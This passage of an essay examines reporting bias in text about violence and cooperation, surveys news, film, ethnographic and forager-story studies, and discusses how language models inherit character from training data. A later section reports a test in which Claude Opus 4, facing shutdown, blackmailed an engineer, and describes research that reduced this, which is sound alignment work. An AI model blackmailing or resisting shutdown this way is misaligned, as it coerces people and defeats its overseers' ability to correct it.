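share of recorded encounters that are violent = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

We can also use the formula to work out a society's rate of violence from its archive, but only if we know *r*. An archive in which a third of the encounters are violent could come from a society where about 1 encounter in 100 was violent and *r* was 50, or from one where about 1 in 10,000 was violent and *r* was 5,000.

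Real text shows a large effect of this kind. In *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme counted how often words appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also counted how often Knext, a program that extracts simple claims about the world from text, had produced a matching claim.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences in web text | Times Knext learned a matching claim |
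|---|---|---|
| spoke | 11.6 million | 372,000 |
| laughed | 3.9 million | 179,000 |
| murdered | 2.8 million | 17,000 |
| breathed | 725,000 | 41,000 |
| hugged | 610,000 | 11,000 |
| blinked | 391,000 | 22,000 |
| was late | 369,000 | 31,000 |
| was on time | 24,000 | 14 |

In the web text, "murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed" and nearly five times as common as "hugged". Breathing is well ahead of murder in Knext's results, so the exact ratios depend on how one counts. But murder appears more often than hugging in both columns, even though hugs would outnumber murders in any plausible society. Speaking and laughing are at the top of both columns, so ordinary social life does get into text, even if people record only a tiny fraction of it.

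News offers a better test, because official statistics show how often the events happened. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compares the number of deaths from each of 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the number of articles mentioning that cause in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of these deaths and received 7 per cent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

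The terrorism figure is probably inflated. It is based on only 16 deaths within the United States, and Hamas attacked Israel in the same year, 2023, so some of the articles may have been about deaths elsewhere. The homicide figure is harder to dismiss, but it is a ratio of shares, so it is not quite the *r* of the formula. In the worked example, violence makes up 0.1 per cent of encounters and 33 per cent of records, a ratio of about 333, although *r* is 500.

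The three outlets covered much the same causes of death despite their political differences. Our World in Data attributes this more to the nature of news and readers' tastes than to editors' politics. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day, while each murder has its own victim and story.

The bias also varies with distance. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes earlier research in which a newspaper reported an event only if it had enough victims, and the number needed rose with distance. It also describes a study of pictures in American news magazines. In Time, 31 per cent of the foreign pictures showed death, compared with 12 per cent of the domestic ones, and the figures for Newsweek were similar. Someone who knew the world only from such magazines would think that foreigners' lives were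 much more violent than Americans'. This distortion may matter more than the total amount of violence for what a model learns about how people treat outsiders.

People can check the news against their own lives, but they still don't fully correct for its slant. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the past year, though crime rates fell a great deal over the period. A model trained on text can check the news only against other text. According to research cited in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), language models partly overcome reporting bias but still tend to reflect the biases of their corpus.

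### Bad news, clicks and films

Publishers have a commercial reason to favour bad news. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, measured this with records from Upworthy, a website famous for its hard-to-resist headlines. Upworthy's editors often wrote 25 headlines for one story, then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random to see which got the most clicks. The main analysis covered 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

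Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. The competing headlines were for the same story, so the difference came from the wording rather than the event. The effect was small, since a 2.3 per cent rise would bring the average click rate from 1.39 per cent to about 1.42 per cent.

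Positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines, at 2.83 per cent of all words against 2.62. The most frequent negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which can describe things other than conflict, such as a bad law. The experiments therefore show that readers are drawn to negative wording, but not that the site was mostly negative or that its negative wording was about conflict. Another site might also have given different results.

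Clicks also affect a training corpus less directly than they affect a publisher's income. A web crawler, which copies pages for an archive, may save a page that ten people read as readily as one that ten million read. But popularity still influences what the crawler finds, because editors write more of what people clicked on last week and other sites copy it. Some developers have also chosen pages partly by whether people recommended them on social media, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found what its title says.

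Fiction has its own bias towards violence. Gardiner's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* describes an analysis of the dialogue of 166,534 English-language films released between 1970 and 2020. The researchers looked for verbs such as "kill" and "murder" in active statements. They counted "she killed him" but not "he was killed", "she didn't kill him" or "did she kill him?", and they left out shooting and stabbing. By this strict measure, 6.97 per cent of the films contained violent language. Such language became more common over the five decades in both crime and non-crime films.

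Babak Fotouhi, the lead author, said in a statement quoted by the television station KEYT that films mention killing far more often than it happens in real life. He is surely right, but the same figures mean that about 93 per cent of the films had no line that met the test. The method would also miss a gunfight in which nobody speaks, and it does not distinguish between a villain's boast, a widow's accusation and a detective's summing-up.

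American crime rates have fallen a lot since the early 1990s, while talk of killing in films increased over a longer period. If a society can become less violent while its films become more so, the amount of violence in text is a poor guide even to whether real violence is rising or falling.

### Happy words

Other measures give a more optimistic picture. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) studied 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. They took about 10,000 of the most common words in each language and paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest). Each word received 50 ratings, about 5 million in total. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5, the neutral point.

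Rarer words were almost as positive as common ones, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few very common words such as "love". The typical score fell by only about 0.1 for every 10,000 places down the list. Words with the same meaning also had similar scores in different languages.

This is compatible with "murdered" being more common than "hugged". Gordon and Van Durme compared reports of particular events, whereas Dodds and colleagues rated the whole common vocabulary, most of which doesn't report an event. A corpus can overrepresent murders and still consist largely of pleasant words.

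Pleasant words are not the same as cooperation, though. An apology is cooperative, but it uses words such as "sorry", "wrong" and "fault". A victory speech may be cheerful throughout, even though it celebrates someone else's defeat. Raters also saw each word alone, so they took the English word "lying" to mean telling falsehoods, although it can mean lying down. When the researchers scored *Moby Dick*, they had to leave out "cried", which usually means "shouted" in that book, and "Coffin", a Nantucket surname.

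Dodds and colleagues note that not every text is positive. The last tenth of *Moby Dick* scores well below the first quarter, partly because words such as "shot", "die" and "evil" become more frequent. The researchers also suggest that the bias may be linked to the long decline of violence described by Pinker, but their ratings include no comparison over time, so they can't show whether language became more positive as people became less violent.

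### What people call good

A more direct approach is to ask which behaviour people praise. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven things: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

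They searched ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's main regions, for passages about ethics and norms. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers read every paragraph, and a third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the relevant ones. Together they found 962 cases in which a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

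| Behaviour | Called good | Called bad | Societies where people called it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 72% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 17 | 0 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of anyone. Other passages about the Chuuk praised respect for property. The percentages in the last column are probably too low, since societies with more pages in the archive also had more of the seven values.

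The 961 to 1 result suggests that human writing favours cooperation, but how strongly depends largely on what the researchers counted as cooperation. Their instructions to coders list avenging a relative's death as a way of helping family, and going to war to defend one's group as a way of helping the group. They also count revenge as reciprocity, alongside returned favours, heroism in battle as bravery, and not stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property. A passage that praised a revenge killing would therefore have counted as evidence for cooperation.

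These choices have a rationale, since the threat of revenge can discourage people from cheating or attacking, and somebody who fights for the group helps its other members. But the choices make the study a poor test of whether text favours cooperation over conflict, because organised violence for one's own side scores as cooperation. The results would look much the same if every society in the sample admired parochial altruism. Curry and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which vengeance by a victim's relatives was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38.

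The list also has no rule against hurting people as such. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom writes that anyone who punched a stranger in the face, anywhere in the world, would have a lot to explain. He thinks the ban on hurting people may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. A broader study could well have found more condemnation of violence.

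One coding decision made people look less cooperative than they were. The independent reader had coded praise for sharing as fairness in many passages. The others removed these passages because they didn't describe settling a dispute and often didn't make clear whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or everyone. Fairness therefore has only 17 cases, although the ethnographies contain ample praise for generosity.

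In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by replacing the readers with a program that counts words. They listed about 2,000 words and phrases for the seven virtues, such as "clan", "gallant", "kept her promise" and "split the difference". The program searched for these in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics, which contained about 1.6 million words. The listed terms made up roughly 2 per cent of an average paragraph. The researchers again found most of the virtues in most societies, with only small differences between regions or between foragers, herders and farmers.

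The program's makers report that it makes many mistakes. They tested it on 2,436 paragraphs that people had already read. It identified 579 as praising family values, but the human readers agreed about only 110 of them, and it missed another 28 that they had found. It estimated that people valued fairness in 58 per cent of the original societies, whereas the readers had found this in 15 per cent. A word such as "clan" can appear in any passage about kinship, including one about a clan feud, whether or not anyone in the passage approves of helping their relatives.

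Alfano and colleagues quote some passages that are more revealing than the totals. Among the Pashtun of Afghanistan and Pakistan, one ethnographer writes, murder is the proper answer to a serious insult. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Montenegrin tribes wanted feuds to end but also respected a clan that kept fighting until it had evened the score. All three peoples also had rules about loyalty and restraint among themselves, so training a model on these passages would expose it to praise for both cooperation and violence.

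The !Kung are the opposite case. According to another of the quoted ethnographers, they placed no value on fighting, and their heroes were healers. Lee's count of their homicides shows how far conduct can depart from such ideals.

### Stories that teach cooperation

Foragers also passed on their values in stories. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, asked three elders of the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines, for the stories they usually told children and one another. The elders told four over three nights. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who will light the sky, prove equally strong and agree to take turns. In another, a winged ant looks for friends among the birds and butterflies because they have wings too, but they turn her away. The other ants welcome her back and make her their queen.

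The researchers concluded that all four stories taught cooperation or equality. They then classified 89 stories from seven forager societies by subject, and about 70 per cent were about social behaviour. Social behaviour often involves cooperation, but the category covers any story that teaches norms or what to expect of other people. Some of these stories could be about whom to marry or what not to eat, so the 70 per cent doesn't measure how many stories favour cooperation.

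Storytelling may also affect how people behave. In 18 Agta camps, Smith and colleagues asked people to name the best storytellers, then had 290 adults play a game in which they could keep or share a resource. Each additional percentage point in nominations for storytelling was associated with an increase of 2.2 percentage points in the amount people gave away. People were also about twice as likely to choose a skilled storyteller as a future campmate. The researchers acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since people who get on well may tell more stories.

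These stories were spoken, and they reached print only because anthropologists recorded them. Most such stories disappeared with the people who told them. Training corpora contain almost nothing of what foragers taught their children over most of the last 300,000 years.

### Depicting violence and approving of it

In another Agta story, a monkey and his friends want to camp by a river, but a giant attacks anyone who comes near. They take turns keeping watch at night, and when the giant arrives, they trick him into a cave where they have hidden nests of bees and ants, and he dies. The monkey's friends congratulate him, then remind him not to become too proud, because an eagle could still eat him. A program that counted violent acts would count the giant's death, but not the lesson a reader would find about standing together and staying humble.

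The same problem affects more serious writing too. The record of a murder trial describes the crime in detail because the court wants to establish who did it and punish them. Many war memoirs are full of killing because the writers want readers to know how terrible it was. In the worked example, 500 of the 1,499 recorded encounters were violent. If 450 of the accounts of those encounters condemn the violence and 50 celebrate it, the archive contains nine condemnations for every celebration, even though about a third of its accounts describe violence.

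Approval is hard to measure partly because reporting bias applies to moral judgements as well as events. A journalist who reports a murder doesn't usually add that murder is wrong, because readers already know it. A search for explicit moral statements would therefore miss much of the condemnation that writers and readers share. Writers express some of that condemnation through their choice of words. Someone who calls a killing a murder is also saying that it was wrong, so those 2.8 million uses of "murdered" are evidence of how much people write about killing and, in most cases, of what they think of it.

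*Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender* counts the violence of heroes and villains separately. Audiences are usually meant to side with the hero, so the hero's violence is more likely to be presented approvingly. Five viewers watched every film and recorded each violent act by a major character. They counted a fight between several characters as one act, but counted each use of a lethal weapon and each death separately. The count is still only a rough guide to approval, because it treats a hero who hits a man to stop him from blowing up a school the same as one who hits a man for fun.

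People seldom write in praise of cruelty for its own sake, but they often praise violence in a good cause, and nearly every army believes it has one. The Pashtun avenger was defending his family's honour, and the monkey was protecting his friends. The writers in a corpus could condemn almost every murder they describe and still give thousands of arguments for why a particular war was necessary. Counting violent acts or kind words would not detect this.

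### What developers keep and repeat

Developers clean web text before training models on it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports an audit of 3 million web pages from Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections of web text. The researchers labelled toxic pages separately from "topical" ones, so that a page didn't count as toxic simply for discussing a harmful subject.

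They classified 4.1 per cent of the Common Crawl pages as toxic. Sexual content accounted for 2.2 per cent of pages, over half of the toxic material, and much of it has little to do with conflict. Illegal activities accounted for 0.82 per cent of pages and ideological harm for 0.24 per cent. The toxic share was 2.11 per cent in C4 and 3.9 per cent in FineWeb. Both collections had been filtered to remove pages containing certain sexual or hateful words, so such filters can differ widely in how well they work.

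Filtering by keyword can also remove the wrong pages. A survivor's account of a racist attack may contain the same insults as the attacker's posts, and a filter that checks only for those words will delete both. The same filter might keep a politely written argument for ethnic cleansing. A corpus can therefore lose some of the text that condemns violence along with the text that promotes it.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* measures harmful content, so the other 96 per cent of Common Crawl is not necessarily cooperative. A page can be harmless without anyone in it helping anyone else, and much of the web consists of things like product descriptions, opening hours and football results. The toxic share also underestimates conflict, because a sober history of the First World War should count as harmless even though it describes millions of deaths.

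Developers also remove duplicates. If 500 news sites publish the same agency report of a murder, a crawler may collect all 500 copies. Developers can reduce these to one, which removes much of the extra weight that the news coverage gave to the murder. But versions that sites rewrote in their own words may remain.

Developers often give their preferred sources more weight by training a model on them more than once. Imagine a corpus of 90 web pages and 10 history books, all of equal length, in which 5 per cent of the web text and 40 per cent of the history is about conflict. Conflict makes up 8.5 per cent of the total. If the developer trains the model on every history book four times, the share rises to nearly 16 per cent. Repeating repair manuals instead would lower it. The developer therefore partly decides how much conflict is in the training data, but may have been thinking only about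 the quality of the prose.

None of these studies compares how much cooperation and conflict appear in a modern training corpus. To do that, researchers would have to sample documents in proportion to how often the model sees them, and have readers record what people do to one another in each passage and whether the writer approves. They would also need rules for difficult cases. For example, Radcliffe-Brown's description of a dawn raid in the Andaman Islands shows men cooperating closely to kill their neighbours, so it counts as both cooperation and conflict.

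Text that depicts nobody, such as a recipe or instructions for fixing a printer, is an even larger difficulty, because someone wrote it to help a stranger, often without pay. If researchers counted that help, cooperation would probably be far more common than conflict in most corpora, but it might not be if they counted only the encounters that people describe.

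## What a model learns from predicting human text

Suppose 10 per cent of the documents in a training corpus show people threatening, cheating or attacking one another, and the rest show them getting along. A model trained on this corpus learns to produce both kinds of document, rather than making everything it writes slightly hostile. The preceding text determines which kind is more likely to follow.

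### How an opening selects a speaker

Suppose that a certain opening, such as a demand with a deadline, appears in 30 per cent of the hostile documents and 1 per cent of the cooperative ones. Out of 1,000 documents, 100 are hostile, and 30 of those begin this way. The other 900 are cooperative, and 9 of those begin this way. A document with this opening is therefore hostile in 30 cases out of 39, or 77 per cent of the time. In general, if *h* is the hostile share of the corpus, *a* is the share of hostile documents with the opening and *b* is the share of cooperative ones with it, then:

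chance that the continuation is hostile = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

If a well-trained model writes 100 continuations of the demand, about 77 will be hostile and 23 friendly, rather than all 100 being lukewarm. With the same model and corpus, the chance of hostility is only about 1 per cent after an opening, such as a word of thanks, that appears in 1 per cent of hostile documents and 10 per cent of cooperative ones.

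Training pushes a model to use clues in the context about who is speaking, because an average character is a bad prediction wherever such clues exist. The less probability the model gave to what the writer actually wrote, the larger its penalty (minus the logarithm of that probability). Suppose we treat "hostile or friendly" as a single prediction. On documents that open with the demand, a model that always gave hostility its overall share of 10 per cent would have an average penalty of about 1.8. A model that gave it 77 per cent, its share in these documents, would have an average penalty of about 0.54.

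Removing hostile text therefore has a less than proportional effect. If developers cut the hostile share from 10 per cent to 5, the chance of a hostile continuation after the demand falls only from 77 per cent to 61. If they cut the share to 1 per cent, the chance is still 23 per cent.

Each later sentence changes the odds again, so a long prompt can outweigh almost any balance of hostile and cooperative documents in the corpus. If an apology follows the demand, and apologies are ten times as common in cooperative documents as in hostile ones, the chance that the document is hostile drops from 77 per cent to 25. If an insult follows instead, and insults are four times as common in hostile documents, the chance rises to 93 per cent.

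Real documents rarely divide so neatly. A novel may contain both a murderer and a judge, so a model has to keep track of characters as well as kinds of document. The formula also describes a perfect predictor, and no real model is perfect. But the general pattern is a little like what anthropologists found among the Walbiri, who raided some neighbours and held ceremonies with others. The Walbiri were responding to how their neighbours behaved, while a base model responds to whatever its prompt resembles.

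### Predicting what people do in games

Shapira and colleagues tested how well this range of behaviour matches that of real people. They compared 120 pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In some, people bargained over a sum of money, negotiated a price, or decided whether to believe a seller who could profit by lying. In others, they played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

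The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and its history up to the decision. They then recorded the probability the model gave each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject", and calculated how closely these probabilities tracked people's choices.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
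| Price negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All games | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The table has 235 comparisons, fewer than 120 for each game, because the researchers left out pairs that predicted too poorly or gave too little probability to the permitted answers. The base models' advantage was generally larger among bigger models. Base models still won about five times as often when both kinds of model received text in the same format, whether plain text or the conversation format that post-trained models normally receive.

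The result reversed when there was no history to learn from. In 2,416 games that people played only once, with about 93,000 human decisions, the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs. It also predicted choices between lotteries, where there is no other player, better in 62 of 90 pairs. In the longer bargaining games, post-trained models predicted the first round better, by 61 to 32, but base models predicted the later rounds better, by 82 to 4.

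This pattern makes it unlikely that post-training simply damaged the models, because damaged models should have done worse everywhere. Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training shifts a model's behaviour from what people do towards what they approve of. The two may be close in a single round, but over several rounds people bluff, bear grudges and punish those who cheated them, which the human raters whose preferences guide post-training seldom reward.

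The paper describes the shift with a formula for the ideal result of post-training:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

Here *r* is the response's score, and *β* is larger when training holds the model closer to its old behaviour. Post-training of this kind makes disapproved behaviour rarer but does not eliminate it. Suppose a base model, continuing a story about someone who has just been cheated, gives retaliation a probability of 60 per cent and forgiveness 40 per cent. If forgiveness scores one point higher and *β* is 0.25, post-training multiplies its weight relative to retaliation by about 55, which raises its probability to 97 per cent. In a context where the base model gave retaliation 99.9 per cent, the same training would still leave retaliation at about 95 per cent.

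Base models are evidently better than post-trained models at predicting how people respond to one another over time, including when they retaliate. The study shows that post-trained models are worse at predicting when people will cooperate, but it is less clear that they expect people to be too kind, because the researchers scored the models by correlation, which ignores any constant error. A model that overestimated everyone's willingness to cooperate by 20 percentage points would get the same score without that error.

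The word "normative" also has two meanings in the paper. One is what human raters approve of, which the researchers did not measure. The other is what game theory recommends, and in games played once, post-trained models' predictions were closer to that than base models' were. But game theory recommends betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so being closer to its recommendations is no sign of being closer to kindness.

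The standard prompt described the participant's role and left the decision blank, so a post-trained model could have filled in what it would do itself instead of predicting what a human would do. When the researchers asked explicitly what a human would do, base models still won 105 to 3 in the bargaining and negotiation games, so this confusion can't explain the result. But the study did not test whether a model that predicts retaliation well would retaliate when acting as an assistant.

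There are narrower limits too. The participants' opponents were language models, though participants either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible. The researchers also couldn't include the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

### Learning an average from what people do

Researchers can also train an AI system on people's actions instead of their writing. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had 300 people in the United States play a cooking game in which two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. In the first round, each participant had the half with the nearer onions and could pass some across to the other chef, who was really a computer program. Helping took time, so it lowered the participant's own score.

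The 110 participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered in that round, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers then trained artificial agents on each group's play using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's actions. For example, an agent might learn how much the players in one group valued the other chef having an onion.

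The agent trained on Latino participants' play put more weight on sharing, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. In a different task, it also donated money to a poorer agent more often. The researchers had helped the agents transfer what they learned to this task by mapping money to the onions in the kitchen.

Unlike next-word prediction, this method produces an average character. The average hides large differences between people, because sharing varied much more within each group than between groups. It may also hide how people respond to one another. Participants who received help from the other chef in the second round shared more in the third than they had in the first, while those who received none hardly changed. The analysis of the agents focused on the groups' different starting levels, so it doesn't show whether an agent would learn to return a favour.

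Learning from actions avoids the reporting bias of the written record. The game recorded every onion that someone passed across, including those nobody would have bothered to write about. But the designers decided what participants could do, and nobody could steal an onion or attack the other chef, so the agents could learn how generous people were but not how they fight.

### Whose values a base model falls back on

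When a prompt contains few clues about the speaker, a base model tends to write like whoever produced most of the similar text in its corpus. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) describes tests of this tendency on an early version of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. Between June and October 2021, before OpenAI had done much to adjust the model's behaviour, the researchers asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures.

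GPT-3's summaries often changed the values of the original texts. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. They turned a feminist text by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on supposed natural differences between the sexes. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values much better.

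The mixture account could explain the change. Much of the English-language debate about guns on the web is American, so a passage about gun laws makes an American speaker likely, even when the passage is Australian. Johnson and colleagues suggest that UN documents resisted the change because many countries had negotiated the wording. The style alone may also have been enough to identify the speaker, because hardly anyone else writes like the UN.

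This is a historical study of a few texts that the researchers chose, so we can't use it to estimate how often such changes happened. The model also seemed to improve noticeably in July, partway through the tests, and nobody can repeat the tests because the model no longer exists.

The paper also cites a more troubling 2021 finding that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence in 66 per cent of its completions, compared with 15 per cent for Christians. A single word about someone's religion was enough to change the likely story. A model can therefore learn from the same corpus to write peacefully about one group and violently about another, which resembles the hostility toward outsiders in parochial altruism.

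### How a model learns what an AI does

Older training text contains almost no examples of an AI assistant speaking as itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched the Pile, a public training corpus of 383 billion tokens, and found no occurrences of the phrase "as an AI language model". The phrase is rare in Dolma, another large corpus, but common in the conversations that developers use for post-training. In the Pile, "I don't have time" is 96 times as common as "I don't have feelings". Pretraining text includes plenty of talking machines, but they are characters people write about, whereas post-training teaches the model to speak as a machine itself.

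If a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model has to draw on stories, news and arguments about AI to continue the text, and some of these are unflattering. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that discussions of superintelligent AI focus heavily on how it could go wrong. A model entering post-training could therefore portray an AI assistant as genuinely well behaved or as only pretending to be.

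In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data cut misaligned answers from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character.

The researchers presented the two possible answers to each question in both orders, so a model with no preference would choose the misaligned one half the time. The starting rate of 45 per cent is close to that, which shows that ordinary text had given the model little inclination to behave well as an AI, not that it had made the model malicious. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51 per cent, which is also close to half. On questions with no matching documents, the rate stayed at 40 per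 cent.

The documents about good AI still had an effect after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think this may be because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target, as the experiment with 4chan text suggested.

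Timing made only a small difference. When the researchers added the good documents only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training, the misaligned rate after post-training was 15.2 per cent, against 13.2 per cent when they added them throughout. If human text works the same way, a small amount of well-chosen material at the end could matter more than the balance of everything before it. But the researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so small differences may be due to chance.

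The effect was also fairly narrow. Many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful act and rejecting it, but the models' scores on a general personality test barely changed. The researchers also tried adding fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion, but the fiction worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. They suggest this is because much of a story is scenery and plot, or because models this small can't apply the lesson of a gentle story to a dangerous situation.

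In a test Anthropic described in 2025, a model acting as a company's AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 per cent of the time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that post-training had mostly failed to prevent this behaviour, rather than encouraging it by mistake. Safety training at the time consisted largely of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

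On the mixture account, the prompt looked like the start of a thriller about a dangerous AI, and the model continued it. A test in a similar scenario supports this. The model often behaved badly when the AI was named Claude, but it did so much more often when the researchers gave the AI another name, presumably because post-training had attached good behaviour to the name Claude.

The researchers then trained models on artificial stories in which an AI behaves well and on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. A large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Models that initially behaved better because of such documents continued to behave better than the others throughout later training with rewards.

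Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from science fiction. Headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) focused on this claim, but it is the least certain part of the researchers' account. They added good stories without removing bad ones, so the improvement doesn't show that the bad stories caused the problem. Tice and colleagues did remove text about AI, which also helped, but their filter took out general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. A model could also have learned blackmail from novels, where human characters often do it.

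It is unclear why stories helped Claude more than the small models. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories spelled out the character's reasons and feelings. Reasons also mattered in another Anthropic experiment, which used sample conversations. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a moral dilemma, worked equally well.

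If that holds more generally, a page that explains why a betrayal was wrong may teach a model more than one that only shows people being loyal. Counting the cooperative and violent acts in a corpus would then miss some of the text that influences the model most.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Passing a test that resembles the training scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a model's character has changed.

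### Changing what the text says about people

These experiments changed what models learned about AI. The argument about human nature concerns what models learn from accounts of people, and there is much less evidence on that.

In the closest experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied documents about the people who use AI. They also tested the effect of quantity by replacing between 0.1 and 100 per cent of a fixed amount of web text with documents about antisocial users. The model endorsed statements describing users as antisocial 13.3 per cent of the time with no such documents, and 64.4 per cent of the time when they made up 1 per cent of the text. In the trust game, the model sent its partner an average of $4.38 at 1 per cent and $3.51 at 100 per cent, so a hundredfold increase in these documents lowered the amount by only another 87 cents.

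A little text about bad people can evidently have a large effect on a model, at least when it is added late in training. But these documents described how people treat AI, not how they treat one another. The 4chan experiment varied the amount of text by hostile people, and base models trained on more of it wrote more toxic text, but abuse on a forum is a poor stand-in for war. Nobody seems to have trained one model on warlike accounts of human history and an otherwise identical model on peaceful ones, then compared how they behave.

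Models trained only on old text could help answer this question. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, trained on recent web pages. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent of it from a collection of digitised library books. That corpus stops just before the First World War, while talkie's includes the war and the decade after it.

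Such models are trained on almost no text about modern AI, so they could help separate what a model learns from people from what it learns from stories about machines. The separation wouldn't be perfect, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, dates from 1920.

So far, researchers have mostly tested these models' factual knowledge. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicts a second world war is unlikely. This is odd given how much of its training text is about the first, and especially odd because Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the second from later documents included in its corpus by mistake. These findings are consistent under the mixture account, since a question about the future may lead talkie to imitate the hopeful writers of the 1920s, while a question about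 the United Nations draws on a different part of its training text.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) found, in an experiment with 240 participants, that talking to a model of this kind made participants less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today, compared with talking to a modern model. The experiment measured participants' beliefs about the past, so it doesn't show how cooperative the model was.

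Training a model on old text also doesn't guarantee that it will have an old character. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade, perhaps because its corpus probably contains more text from the later decades. To teach talkie to converse, its makers began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, but then used Claude to judge its answers, so any courtesy it displays could come from Victorian manners or from a model made in 2026. Luo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking every sample answer from text written before 1914.

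The fairest comparison would therefore be between the base versions of talkie and its twin. This comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of values, because old books also differ from web pages in their subjects, and scanning errors make them harder to learn from. But both models already exist, and Levine and colleagues report no test of how either plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

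## How finished models behave in cooperation games and simulated wars

Researchers have often tested finished models, those that have been through post-training, in games where cooperation conflicts with self-interest. Some models cooperate far more than people do, and others cheat whenever it benefits them. The same model may do either, depending on the rules, which makes it hard to tell how much of its behavior comes from human text.

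### Small models that cooperate with strangers

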